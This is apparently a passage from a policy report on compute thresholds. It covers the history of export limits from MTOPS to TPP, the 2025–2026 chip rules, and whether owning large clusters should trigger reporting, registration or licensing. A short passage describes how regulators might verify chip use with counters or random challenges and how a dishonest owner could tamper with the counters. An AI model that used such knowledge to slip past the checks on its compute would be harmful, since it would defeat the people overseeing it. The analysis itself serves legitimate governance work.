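Officials based these limits on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the industry expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so the government set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added this limit to the regulations, along with one of 45,000 for countries that caused less concern.

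The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that the system did not work. It controlled individual machines, but a buyer could link many slower ones that needed no licence. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the restricted countries.

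Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had no manufacturer's software and had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Federal agencies disagreed about how much this mattered. The State Department argued that clusters had made high-performance computing impossible to control, while an October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine.

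GAO also objected that officials had barely considered what the newly released computers could do. A 1998 study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was based on a forecast that proved wrong. An industry coalition had asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and manufacturers told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted the ten companies named in the President's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server.

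By then MTOPS was also a poor measure of speed. It counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap desktop chips now did very quickly, and so overstated some computers' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only floating-point calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. This measure multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second after weighting. A computer with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion.

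The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered simply counting processors, or including the speed of memory and of the links between processors, but found that these alternatives were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

During the rewrite, officials also found a provision that used a level of 500 MTOPS, which BIS admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit several times. The 2006 limit also became outdated, and BIS raised it in 2016, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). One of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would score about 10 weighted teraflops even at the lower weighting, 13 times the 2006 limit.

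### Total processing performance

A measure that counts only 64-bit arithmetic would be useless for AI chips, because Rubin is about 120 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones. US controls on AI chips instead use total processing performance (TPP), which MIRI borrowed for its draft treaty. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers.

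A chip comes under the strictest controls if it scores at least 4,800 TPP, which is 30 per cent of an H100's score. It also comes under them if it scores at least 1,600 TPP and has a "performance density" of 5.92 or more, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Performance density is essentially TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

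BIS introduced the density test in October 2023. The previous year's controls had depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining a larger number of small data-centre chips. GAO had described much the same problem in 2000.

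### The AI Diffusion rule and its replacement

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule extended chip licensing to nearly the whole world (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). Eighteen allied destinations could buy freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were barred from buying. Most others had a national limit that rose each quarter to a cumulative 790 million TPP (Arnold & Porter, 2025). BIS would presume approval for licence applications until a country reached its limit, then refuse them.

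A company with approved status could import more. By 2027 its limit in each country would have been 5.064 billion TPP, according to MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*. Small buyers needed no licence for up to 26.9 million TPP a year. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reports that these orders required only a notification to the government and did not count towards the national limit. The buyer also had to notify BIS when it reached the annual maximum, according to *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters.

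The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion rule's requirements took effect, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026, GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have sent to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, warned exporters that the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

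BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which sets a new threshold. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

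Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. These sites can be far apart, unlike those covered by the 2023 order's definition of a cluster.

The table converts these limits into chips. For Rubin it uses the higher of the chip's two scores, 140,000 TPP.

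| Limit | TPP | H100s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access for companies from embargoed countries (in force) | 12 million | about 760 | about 86 |
| Small buyer, per year (rescinded) | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | about 190 |
| Country without special status, through 2027 (rescinded) | 790 million | about 50,000 | about 5,600 |
| Approved company, per country, by 2027 (rescinded) | 5.064 billion | about 320,000 | about 36,000 |

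Two 72-chip Rubin racks are enough to cross the threshold now in force. BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule combines sites.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that recipients with US headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reporting. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for preapproved companies. These requirements do not create a register of clusters inside the United States.

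### How far the 10²⁰ threshold has drifted

The executive order's provisional threshold of 10²⁰ OP/s stayed unchanged until the order was revoked. At 16-bit speed without sparsity, that threshold equals about 101,000 H100s.

The largest cluster in the world at the end of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, which was almost exactly the threshold. Epoch AI also found that the leading AI supercomputers had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, which suggests the largest had about 40,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. By November 2026, OpenAI's Abilene campus had about a million H100-equivalents, ten times the threshold.

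The number of sites above the threshold is harder to establish, but Epoch AI's database of 99 AI sites allows a rough estimate. Depending on the chips, 10²⁰ OP/s takes about 80 to 110 MW of computing equipment. The 99 sites together have 15.7 GW, an average of 159 MW each. A few very large campuses raise that average, so the typical site must be smaller. If the sizes follow a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones, a plausible median is between 70 and 95 MW. About 35 to 55 of the sites would then exceed the threshold.

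This figure is inferred from totals rather than counted, and it treats each site as one cluster. The database also misses some sites. Still, the number has clearly grown from about one at the end of 2024 to several dozen. With 8-bit numbers, the same method gives about 55 to 80 sites. BIS estimated in September 2024 that its thresholds covered zero to 15 companies, but one company can own many sites.

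The cost of a cluster at the threshold has fallen much more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, at $7 billion for 200,000 chips. A cluster half that size, roughly at the threshold, would have cost about $3.5 billion. The performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months and their cost every twelve months, so the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 21 per cent a year.

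| | Largest known site (H100-equivalents) | Sites above 10²⁰ OP/s | Hardware cost at 10²⁰ OP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about 40,000 | probably none | $4.7 billion |
| End of 2024 | about 100,000 | about one | $3.7 billion |
| November 2026 | 1 million or more | about 35 to 55 | $2.4 billion |

The costs are projections from the March 2025 figure, and the last one may be too low because chip rental prices rose in early 2026. The threshold covers many more sites mainly because companies are spending far more, and only partly because chips have become better value. Crossing it today still requires a budget of billions.

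If the same trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would have a capacity of 2 × 10²² OP/s and cost $200 billion. A cluster of 10²⁰ OP/s would then cost about $1 billion and have 0.5% of the leading system's capacity.

### Who gets to change the number

The 2023 order left the threshold to the Commerce Department. An agency can act quickly, and the export limit of 190,000 MTOPS took effect about two months after the President announced it. But an agency can also leave a number unchanged for years, and companies have a strong incentive to lobby it. In the Itanium case, Commerce officials told GAO that they had not studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. An administration could also set the threshold just high enough to exempt a friendly company's cluster, or just low enough to cover a critic's. It could also stop enforcing the limits by press release,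 as happened with the Diffusion rule.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require Congress to approve changes to its training-compute threshold. The same procedure would work just as well for a hardware threshold. It would prevent an agency from quietly exempting a company, but it would also let a committee chair or a determined minority in the Senate block an update that almost everyone else considered sensible. If the leading clusters kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay would leave them about six times as large relative to the threshold.

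Congress tried a milder version with computer exports. A 1998 defence law required the President to justify each increase in the threshold in a report covering foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. Some changes had to wait six months after the report, which Congress later shortened to 60 days. GAO found the reports inadequate in 2000 and 2002, and again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), but the increases went ahead.

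The law was better at preventing the controls on high-performance computers from being abolished. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending them, but the law obliged him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing its requirements.

Indexing the threshold to the industry would avoid repeated decisions about where to set it. For example, a law could cover any cluster with at least a tenth of the capacity of the largest one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the export of certain chips to China, is a precedent. One of its conditions is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers for use in the United States. This limit rises and falls with US sales, so BIS does not have to revise it.

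A threshold would be harder to index to cluster size than to shipments. The owner of the largest cluster could raise everybody's threshold by declaring two linked sites as a single cluster, or hold it down by keeping a new site secret. Using the average of the ten largest clusters would weaken any one company's influence, but someone would have to measure all ten in an agreed number format. Whoever published the figure could also delay its release.

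The index would also let medium-sized owners stop reporting without reducing their hardware. A tenth of the largest cluster was about 10,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and at least 100,000 by November 2026, so a company that had 50,000 throughout that period would have gone from reporting to not reporting.

The remaining option is to set revision dates in advance. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the Diffusion rule went further by writing the increases into the regulation. An approved company's limit was due to rise from 3.48 billion TPP in the third quarter of 2026 to 4.27 billion in the fourth. Companies can plan around such a schedule, but it depends on a forecast, and the Itanium episode shows that forecasts can be badly wrong even a few months ahead.

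A review is more flexible, although reviewers can miss the deadline or decide to change nothing. A law could guard against that by naming a default threshold that takes effect if they do not act, but anyone who preferred the default would then have a reason to obstruct the review. For a reporting duty, a lower default seems safer. If officials neglected the review, the government would receive too many reports, whereas a higher default would leave it with too few, and it might not notice.

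### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Suppose a government had wanted in October 2023 to cover only clusters more powerful than any that existed. To keep its threshold at the same multiple of the leading cluster's capacity, it would have had to raise the threshold about 17-fold by November 2026, to 1.7 × 10²¹ OP/s. That is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, so not even Abilene would have to report.

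If the government instead wanted to know who could train a model of a given capability, the threshold should have fallen. MIRI estimates that the computation needed halves every eight months, which implies lowering the threshold by a factor of about 25 over the same period, to 4 × 10¹⁸ OP/s, or roughly 4,100 H100s. The thresholds for the two aims would now differ by a factor of about 400.

Officials raised the export limits as faster computers became common, because an export licence achieves little if the buyer can get an equally fast machine from another country. This reason does not apply to reporting, since a government can still ask the owner of a common computer to report it. Hardware also does not become less dangerous because more people have it. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an account that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. Such a computer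 was just as useful for designing aircraft after the export limit rose above that speed.

The case for raising the threshold therefore rests mostly on the burden of reporting for companies. That case is weak at 10²⁰ OP/s, because a few weeks of paperwork is a small burden for a company that can spend $2.4 billion on chips. It is stronger at 4 × 10¹⁸ OP/s, where the hardware would cost about $130 million at 2025 prices, which is within reach of a bank or a drug company that has no interest in building frontier models. The 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could have formed about 3,000 to 4,000 clusters of that size, though the real number was certainly lower because so many chips were in much larger clusters.

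A government could ask less of small owners instead of exempting them. The Diffusion rule did something similar for chip purchases, requiring a simple notification for small orders and a licence for larger ones. Owners of clusters above 4 × 10¹⁸ OP/s could send a one-page annual notice with the location, the owner and the number of chips, while the full quarterly questionnaire would start at 10²⁰ OP/s. Officials could then lower the threshold for the notice as training became more efficient, without giving each newly covered company hundreds of hours of work.

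## Should owning infrastructure be a trigger of its own?

A one-page annual notice would cost the owner of 4,100 H100s very little, but a government still needs a reason to demand one from a company that may never train a model. The EU and California attach their main AI duties to training. The 2023 US order attached a duty to hardware as well, and the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Anyone who wants to train a leading AI model, or run one on a massive scale, needs very large computing capacity.
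2. The authorities can find out who holds such capacity earlier, and prove it more easily, than they can find out what the holder does with it.
3. Laws triggered by training miss some of the activity that worries regulators.
4. A duty on holders costs little, and few companies have to bear it.

The conclusion is that holding very large capacity should bring a duty into force by itself, whatever the hardware is doing.

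The premises come from different sources. Belfield argues, as do Heim and colleagues, that the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres. Ansari argues that computing hardware is easier to detect and count than data or algorithms. MIRI (2024) lists what training compute does not capture. The estimate that the cost would be low comes from BIS's 2024 proposal.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a list of large holders would be useful and take little effort to compile. A government could still wait to impose any duty until a holder used the hardware for AI. "A duty" could also mean sending an email or complying with a ban, and premises that justify requiring the email may be much too weak to justify the ban.

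### Capacity and danger

Belfield assumes that larger training runs will keep producing more capable models. If so, regulators can concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because nobody else could afford the data centres. Belfield adds that the case for this focus would be much weaker if the gains from scale ran out, if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

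Algorithms have improved since then, and companies have begun to link distant sites. The best models still require enormous clusters, but any fixed level of ability requires less hardware each year. A threshold of 10²⁰ OP/s therefore works much better for finding the next leading model than for finding a copy of an older dangerous one.

An opponent of an ownership trigger can accept that dangerous AI requires large computing capacity but argue that owning such capacity is not dangerous in itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that even training compute is not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be, and owning a cluster is a step further removed from harm than training a model. Much of the world's hardware is also used for ordinary work. The five leading developers probably used less than half of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, and large computers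 are used to simulate the climate, model molecules and calculate financial risks.

An ownership trigger for reporting can be worthwhile even if most of the companies it flags are harmless, just as a medical screening test can be worthwhile even if most of the people it flags are healthy. Suppose 50 companies hold clusters above the threshold and only ten of them do anything that worries the government. At BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year each, the other 40 would spend about 13,300 hours a year on reports that turned out to be unnecessary, roughly the work of seven full-time employees. That is a small burden compared with the benefit of finding the ten. A rule that flagged the same 50 companies but kept their clusters switched off would be very bad, because it would idle the clusters of 40 harmless companies.

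### What outsiders can prove

Belfield compares AI hardware with nuclear material. Each controlled good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Data centres above a certain size are also expensive and hard to hide.

Outsiders can see less than this suggests, because they see only a building and its power supply. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often someone relying on electricity readings would mistake other heavy computing for AI training. An official needs a company's records or an inspection to prove that the company holds 100,000 AI chips on one network.

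Chip counts are only easier to prove by comparison, though, because the use of a chip is even harder to prove. H100s already contain counters that record operations, memory accesses and power consumption, so in principle a regulator could use them to check how much work a chip has done. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because they were built for debugging and can be accessed through the chip's own control software. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, which would take another four years to become common. If those meters arrive, training totals will be almost as easy to prove as chip counts, and this part of the case for a hardware trigger will be much weaker.

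Reporting the size of infrastructure also does not show what the hardware is running. MIRI's proposed question about how use is split between training, inference and tasks unrelated to AI would help, but officials would find the answers about as hard to check as a developer's estimate of its own training compute. Only the hardware figures would be easier to check.

The hardware figures would still make other checks possible. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. If a tenth of the chips on a list were secretly busy, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. But the auditor can test only declared chips, because the sample has to be drawn from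 a list.

### Could developers report the clusters they use?

Training-compute thresholds can miss large inference fleets and efficiently trained models, but a law can partly correct this without a hardware trigger. The trigger determines which companies have duties, and the law can require those companies to report on anything. For example, a developer that has trained one model above the threshold could have to report every cluster it rents and every model it runs internally.

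California's state government recommended something close to this in November 2026. Under the proposal, which Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, large AI companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. The recommendations go to the legislature, which returns on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, welcomed several of them but did not mention the cap.

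Requiring developers to report has advantages. OpenAI would appear under its own name, although it mostly rents its hardware, and the Abilene campus would produce one entry instead of up to three. A state can also impose this duty, within limits, on companies that do business there but are based elsewhere. By contrast, a Californian register of clusters in California would leave out Abilene, which is in Texas.

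Their main weakness is that the developer supplies all the figures. Suppose a developer reports that it uses 400,000 H100-equivalents and devotes 10 per cent of them to AI research by AI systems, but it also rents an unreported 200,000 and uses them all for the same research. The true share is 240,000 out of 600,000, or 40 per cent. Reports from cloud companies that named their largest customers would show the missing 200,000. Wiblin sees a related problem in the wording, because companies could avoid the cap by relabelling their AI research. Counting chips would leave them less room to do this.

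Heim and colleagues say that AI companies' own reports may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. They want duties on compute providers to complement the rules for developers. This seems right for cases that developers' reports cannot cover, such as a company that runs a freely downloadable model on 150,000 chips or a laboratory that hides a training run. Those cases may be rare, but a government without a list of large chip holders would have trouble finding out whether they are.

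### Secrecy and competition

A central list of clusters could help spies and saboteurs, as MIRI concedes, but how much depends on what it contains. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the location and power capacity of 99 AI sites, so an official list of addresses and chip counts would add some missing sites and more reliable figures. MIRI suggested asking for much more, including details that a hostile government would value highly: which staff can reach the hardware, how the operator detects intruders, how long it keeps activity logs and who would make decisions in an emergency.

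A list of sizes would also not show where the most valuable models are. Anthropic now restricts its most sensitive training and inference to clusters with tightly limited access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, and a chip count would not identify those clusters. A careful law could require operators to report only location, size and contact details, and to keep their security plans on site for an inspector to read.

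Some critics worry more about competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle". The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors. Both articles attack plans to slow AI development, and neither discusses requirements to report hardware.

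Their point is weak against a reporting duty at 10²⁰ OP/s. A company that has spent $2.4 billion on chips can handle two weeks of paperwork a quarter, whether or not it is new. Heim and colleagues also expect their plan to have limited effects on competition, because it concerns only very large providers and customers. The objection is much stronger against MIRI's 16-chip threshold, which would cover start-ups and university departments.

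### Moving abroad

Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight, and say that their own scheme's success depends on other countries adopting it. They also expect foreign governments to worry about their data, and this worry could hurt American cloud companies' sales.

A light reporting duty gives companies little reason to move their infrastructure abroad. Connecting a new site to the grid can take years, while complying with the proposed US rule would have taken about 333 hours a year. The rule would also have covered American companies' foreign branches, so they would still have had to report after moving their chips. A licence requirement gives companies a stronger reason to move, since a refusal could make billions of dollars' worth of hardware useless at home.

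Supporters of strict controls answer that restricting trade in AI chips could leave companies with fewer places to go. Belfield proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI rules could import the most advanced chips. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* reports that a US bill of March 2026, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections. But such rules would turn a national reporting scheme into a global system of chip controls, with far higher costs.

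### From reporting to licensing

Opponents of regulation often warn that a small duty will grow into a large one, and Belfield, who supports regulation, describes how that could happen. Operators would first notify the government of large data centres. Auditors could later receive detailed but anonymous usage reports, and regulators could eventually inspect the sites. Notices of planned training runs could become risk assessments and then requests for permission. Governments could also stop companies that broke the rules from accumulating large numbers of chips. Belfield expects the early structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonize standards.

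Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction. The company supported transparency laws in 2025. In June 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, including government power to block dangerous models. He wrote that evidence gathered through transparency could help lawmakers draft more precise laws once the risks became clearer, so the early reports were partly preparation for stricter rules. The essay does not mention hardware licences.

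Regulation does not inevitably grow stricter. The US government relaxed its export limits on fast computers almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, and the 2024 cluster rule has never taken effect. Congress could also forbid officials to use a report to refuse or delay a cluster, so that requiring a licence would take a new law.

A future Congress could pass that law, and an existing list would make licensing quicker to introduce. Someone who thinks licensing is a mistake therefore has some reason to oppose reporting, while someone who is unsure might want the list now, because building it during an emergency would take too long.

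### The argument run three times

The argument for making ownership a trigger works best for a requirement to report a facility's location, size and responsible company. This requires only a fairly loose link between capacity and danger, since a false alarm just means that a company files an unnecessary form. Nobody has to observe what the chips are doing. The law can also be somewhat vague, because a company that can't tell whether two buildings are one cluster can report both. The government would need a use for the information, such as checking developers' claims or knowing whom to call after a serious incident.

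A register would remain useful for longer than the reports in the 2024 proposal, because holders would have to update it when they sold or moved the hardware. Under that proposal, a company could have stopped reporting to BIS while its cluster was still running. Keeping a register would add a modest amount of paperwork.

The larger difference is that if a holder must register before switching on its machines, an unregistered cluster is unlawful from the first day. A definition that leaves the number format or the boundary of a cluster unclear could put an honest company in breach. Registration therefore needs a more precise threshold than reporting does, and probably a grace period for companies that cross it by connecting two networks. With those changes, the argument still supports registration at 10²⁰ OP/s. The argument for registration at 16 chips also depends on the claim that small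 clusters are dangerous enough to track, which few people outside MIRI's school of thought accept.

**Licensing.** Under a licensing law, the holder has to wait for permission and may not get it. Suppose a company has just connected 101,000 H100s and the authority takes another 90 days to decide. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the company would lose up to $436 million. A full year of quarterly reports under the proposed BIS rule would cost about $33,000, at $100 an hour for staff time. The delay could cost about 13,000 times as much, so the premise that the duty is cheap no longer holds. The company could reduce or avoid the loss by applying while it was still building, but only if the authority decided on time.

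An authority that approves new clusters also needs a standard for refusing them, but whether a cluster is safe depends on what someone decides to run on it. The authority could require good locks, a working shutdown procedure and checks on customers. These conditions all concern how the operator behaves, and the authority could impose them through ordinary rules and fines without requiring approval for each new cluster.

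Licensing makes more sense to people who believe that one undetected training run could do catastrophic, irreparable damage. MIRI, *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre all start from a similar belief. Doubts about testing models also lead in this direction. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, argue that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, a rule that depends on judging each model will fail, and a limit on hardware or a halt to development becomes more attractive. This case rests on the risk of catastrophe and the limits of testing, and the ease of counting hardware adds little to it.

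Harm from the building itself is a separate case. The Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction of new AI data centres until the country had strong safeguards, partly because of their effects on electricity prices and the environment. A data centre uses electricity whatever it computes, so construction is a sensible trigger for rules about power. The bill also requires government review of AI products before release, but construction is much less closely connected to those products, because the ban would also cover a data centre for medical research.

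A later bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would regulate AI more directly. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would require federal approval before advanced AI systems are deployed, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The approval described there applies to the AI system, not the data centre.

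### Four test holders

Four hypothetical holders show what each kind of trigger would catch. The capacity threshold is 10²⁰ OP/s and the training threshold 10²⁶ operations.

| Holder | Capacity alone | Capacity plus AI use | Training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory with 10,000 Rubin chips, mostly for simulations | Covered if 4-bit operations count | Depends on how the law measures AI use | Covered only if it trains a model above the threshold |
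| A cloud firm with 150,000 H100s that only serves finished models | Covered | Covered if inference counts as AI use | Not covered |
| A bank with 3,000 Rubin chips, all switched off | Covered if 4-bit operations count | Not covered | Not covered |
| A developer that owns no chips and trains a model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on rented clusters | Covered only if renting counts as holding | The same | Covered |

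A short report is reasonable for the **national laboratory**, with an exemption for details of secret work. The case looks like a clear false alarm because the government pays for the machine and already knows where it is, but a report would still let officials keep a complete list, and the machine could do serious AI work when it is otherwise idle. At 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would provide about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a tenth of a year, five times the EU's training threshold. A licence would be redundant, because the government already gives its permission when it approves the budget.

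The case for a separate trigger is strongest for the cloud firm. A law that covers only training would not apply to it, even though the firm could run a very large number of AI systems at once or quickly switch its chips to training. If the firm had to register, the government would know whom to contact in an emergency, but requiring a licence could interrupt services that customers depend on. If the government's main worry is a sudden switch to training, it could require the firm to give notice before making a large part of the cluster available for training.

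The **bank** is a case of possession alone, with no activity to regulate. Suppose it bought the chips for a project that it later cancelled. At 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, they could reach the EU's training threshold in about 24 days, but they are harmless while switched off. A quarterly questionnaire about models would waste the bank's time and the regulator's. The most useful information would be the name of the buyer if the bank sold the chips, which a register could record but a single report could not. A licence would serve almost no purpose until someone wanted to switch the chips on.

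The **developer that owns nothing** may be the most important of the four to a regulator, and a duty on owners would miss it. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their hardware. A law could treat long exclusive leases as possession, but a developer that spreads its work over several providers might still not possess any single cluster. A hardware trigger therefore cannot replace a duty on developers in this case, even with a very low threshold. The company should report as a developer, and its cloud providers should name it as a large customer so that officials can compare the two reports.

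### Adding AI use to the trigger

A combined trigger would apply only to holders that have large capacity and use it for AI. It would exempt the bank and a laboratory that ran only weather models. H.R. 9183, the House bill on data centres' environmental effects, comes close to this by covering only large facilities that house AI equipment, though coverage does not depend on how the equipment is used.

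Making the trigger also depend on how hardware is used gives up much of the advantage that hardware has as evidence. Officials would have to know what a cluster was doing before they knew whether its owner had to report it. An owner that wanted to avoid reporting could call its cluster a scientific computer, and the government might never inspect it. Cloud companies might not know what their own clusters are being used for. An operator can also change the use of its chips far more quickly than a government can collect quarterly reports.

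Coverage also depends on how the rule measures AI use. A rule for clusters used "mainly" for AI would exclude the national laboratory in the example, even if it trained a model of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in a tenth of the year. A threshold based on the total number of operations spent on AI would cover the laboratory, but it would again require verifying such totals, which is difficult.

A combined trigger is more useful for the second stage of a scheme. Capacity alone could trigger a short notice with one question about AI use. Holders that answered yes would receive a longer questionnaire about security, customers and the division between training and inference. A false "no" would be a violation in itself, and the answer to MIRI's question about tasks unrelated to AI would give inspectors a specific claim to check. The bank and the weather centre would spend an hour or two a year on the notice.

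The alternative is to have no infrastructure trigger and rely on duties for developers. Anthropic published a detailed framework of this kind alongside Amodei's June essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

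The financial tests protect newcomers, which partly answers the complaint about cartels, but they leave a gap. At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, renting H100s costs about $14 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $140 million for one of 10²⁶. A laboratory with rich backers and no revenue could therefore complete several runs above California's threshold in a year, spend less than $1 billion, and so have no duties under the framework.

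A capacity trigger at 10²⁰ OP/s might not identify that laboratory either. The laboratory could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year on about 8,000 H100s, and if it rented them from a small provider, no cluster would cross the threshold. A large provider would have to report its cluster, but the report would reveal the laboratory only if it named customers. Much of the benefit of a hardware trigger therefore depends on what holders must disclose about their customers.

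### What the 2026 pacing proposals ask for

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi describes the request as preparation for future coordination, not a call to change the pace now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

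The letter's request does not mention hardware reporting. The existing work it would build on is the monitoring of frontier model releases. The "technical and governance tools" it mentions could include a register of clusters, but they could instead be better tests or a treaty, so signing the letter does not show support for a register.

Amodei's proposals are more specific. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on safety can keep up. The November sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for legislation on frontier AI:

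- risk assessments, including for training and internal use;
- tests and audits, with government power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks;
- independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's;
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor;
- safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

All five apply to companies that develop AI at or near the frontier, and none requires companies to report hardware.

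Amodei does want controls on hardware, but for a different purpose. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. Those measures would restrict who can get computing power, but Washington would not learn from them how much of it American companies hold.

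The omission does not mean that Amodei opposes such reports. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum. Embedded evaluators might also make a register less necessary for the companies they work in, because someone with an employee's access could see which clusters a developer uses and what runs on them, far more than an outside official could learn from a count of chips.

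However, evaluators can work only in companies the government already knows about. To enforce a waiting period across the industry, the government would also need to know whether anyone else had enough hardware to train a comparable model, and a list of large clusters is one of the few ways to find out. California's recommendations are closer to hardware reporting than the letter or Amodei's principles, since companies would have to account for their computing power every quarter. But they too apply only to AI companies, so someone who merely owned the chips would not have to report them.
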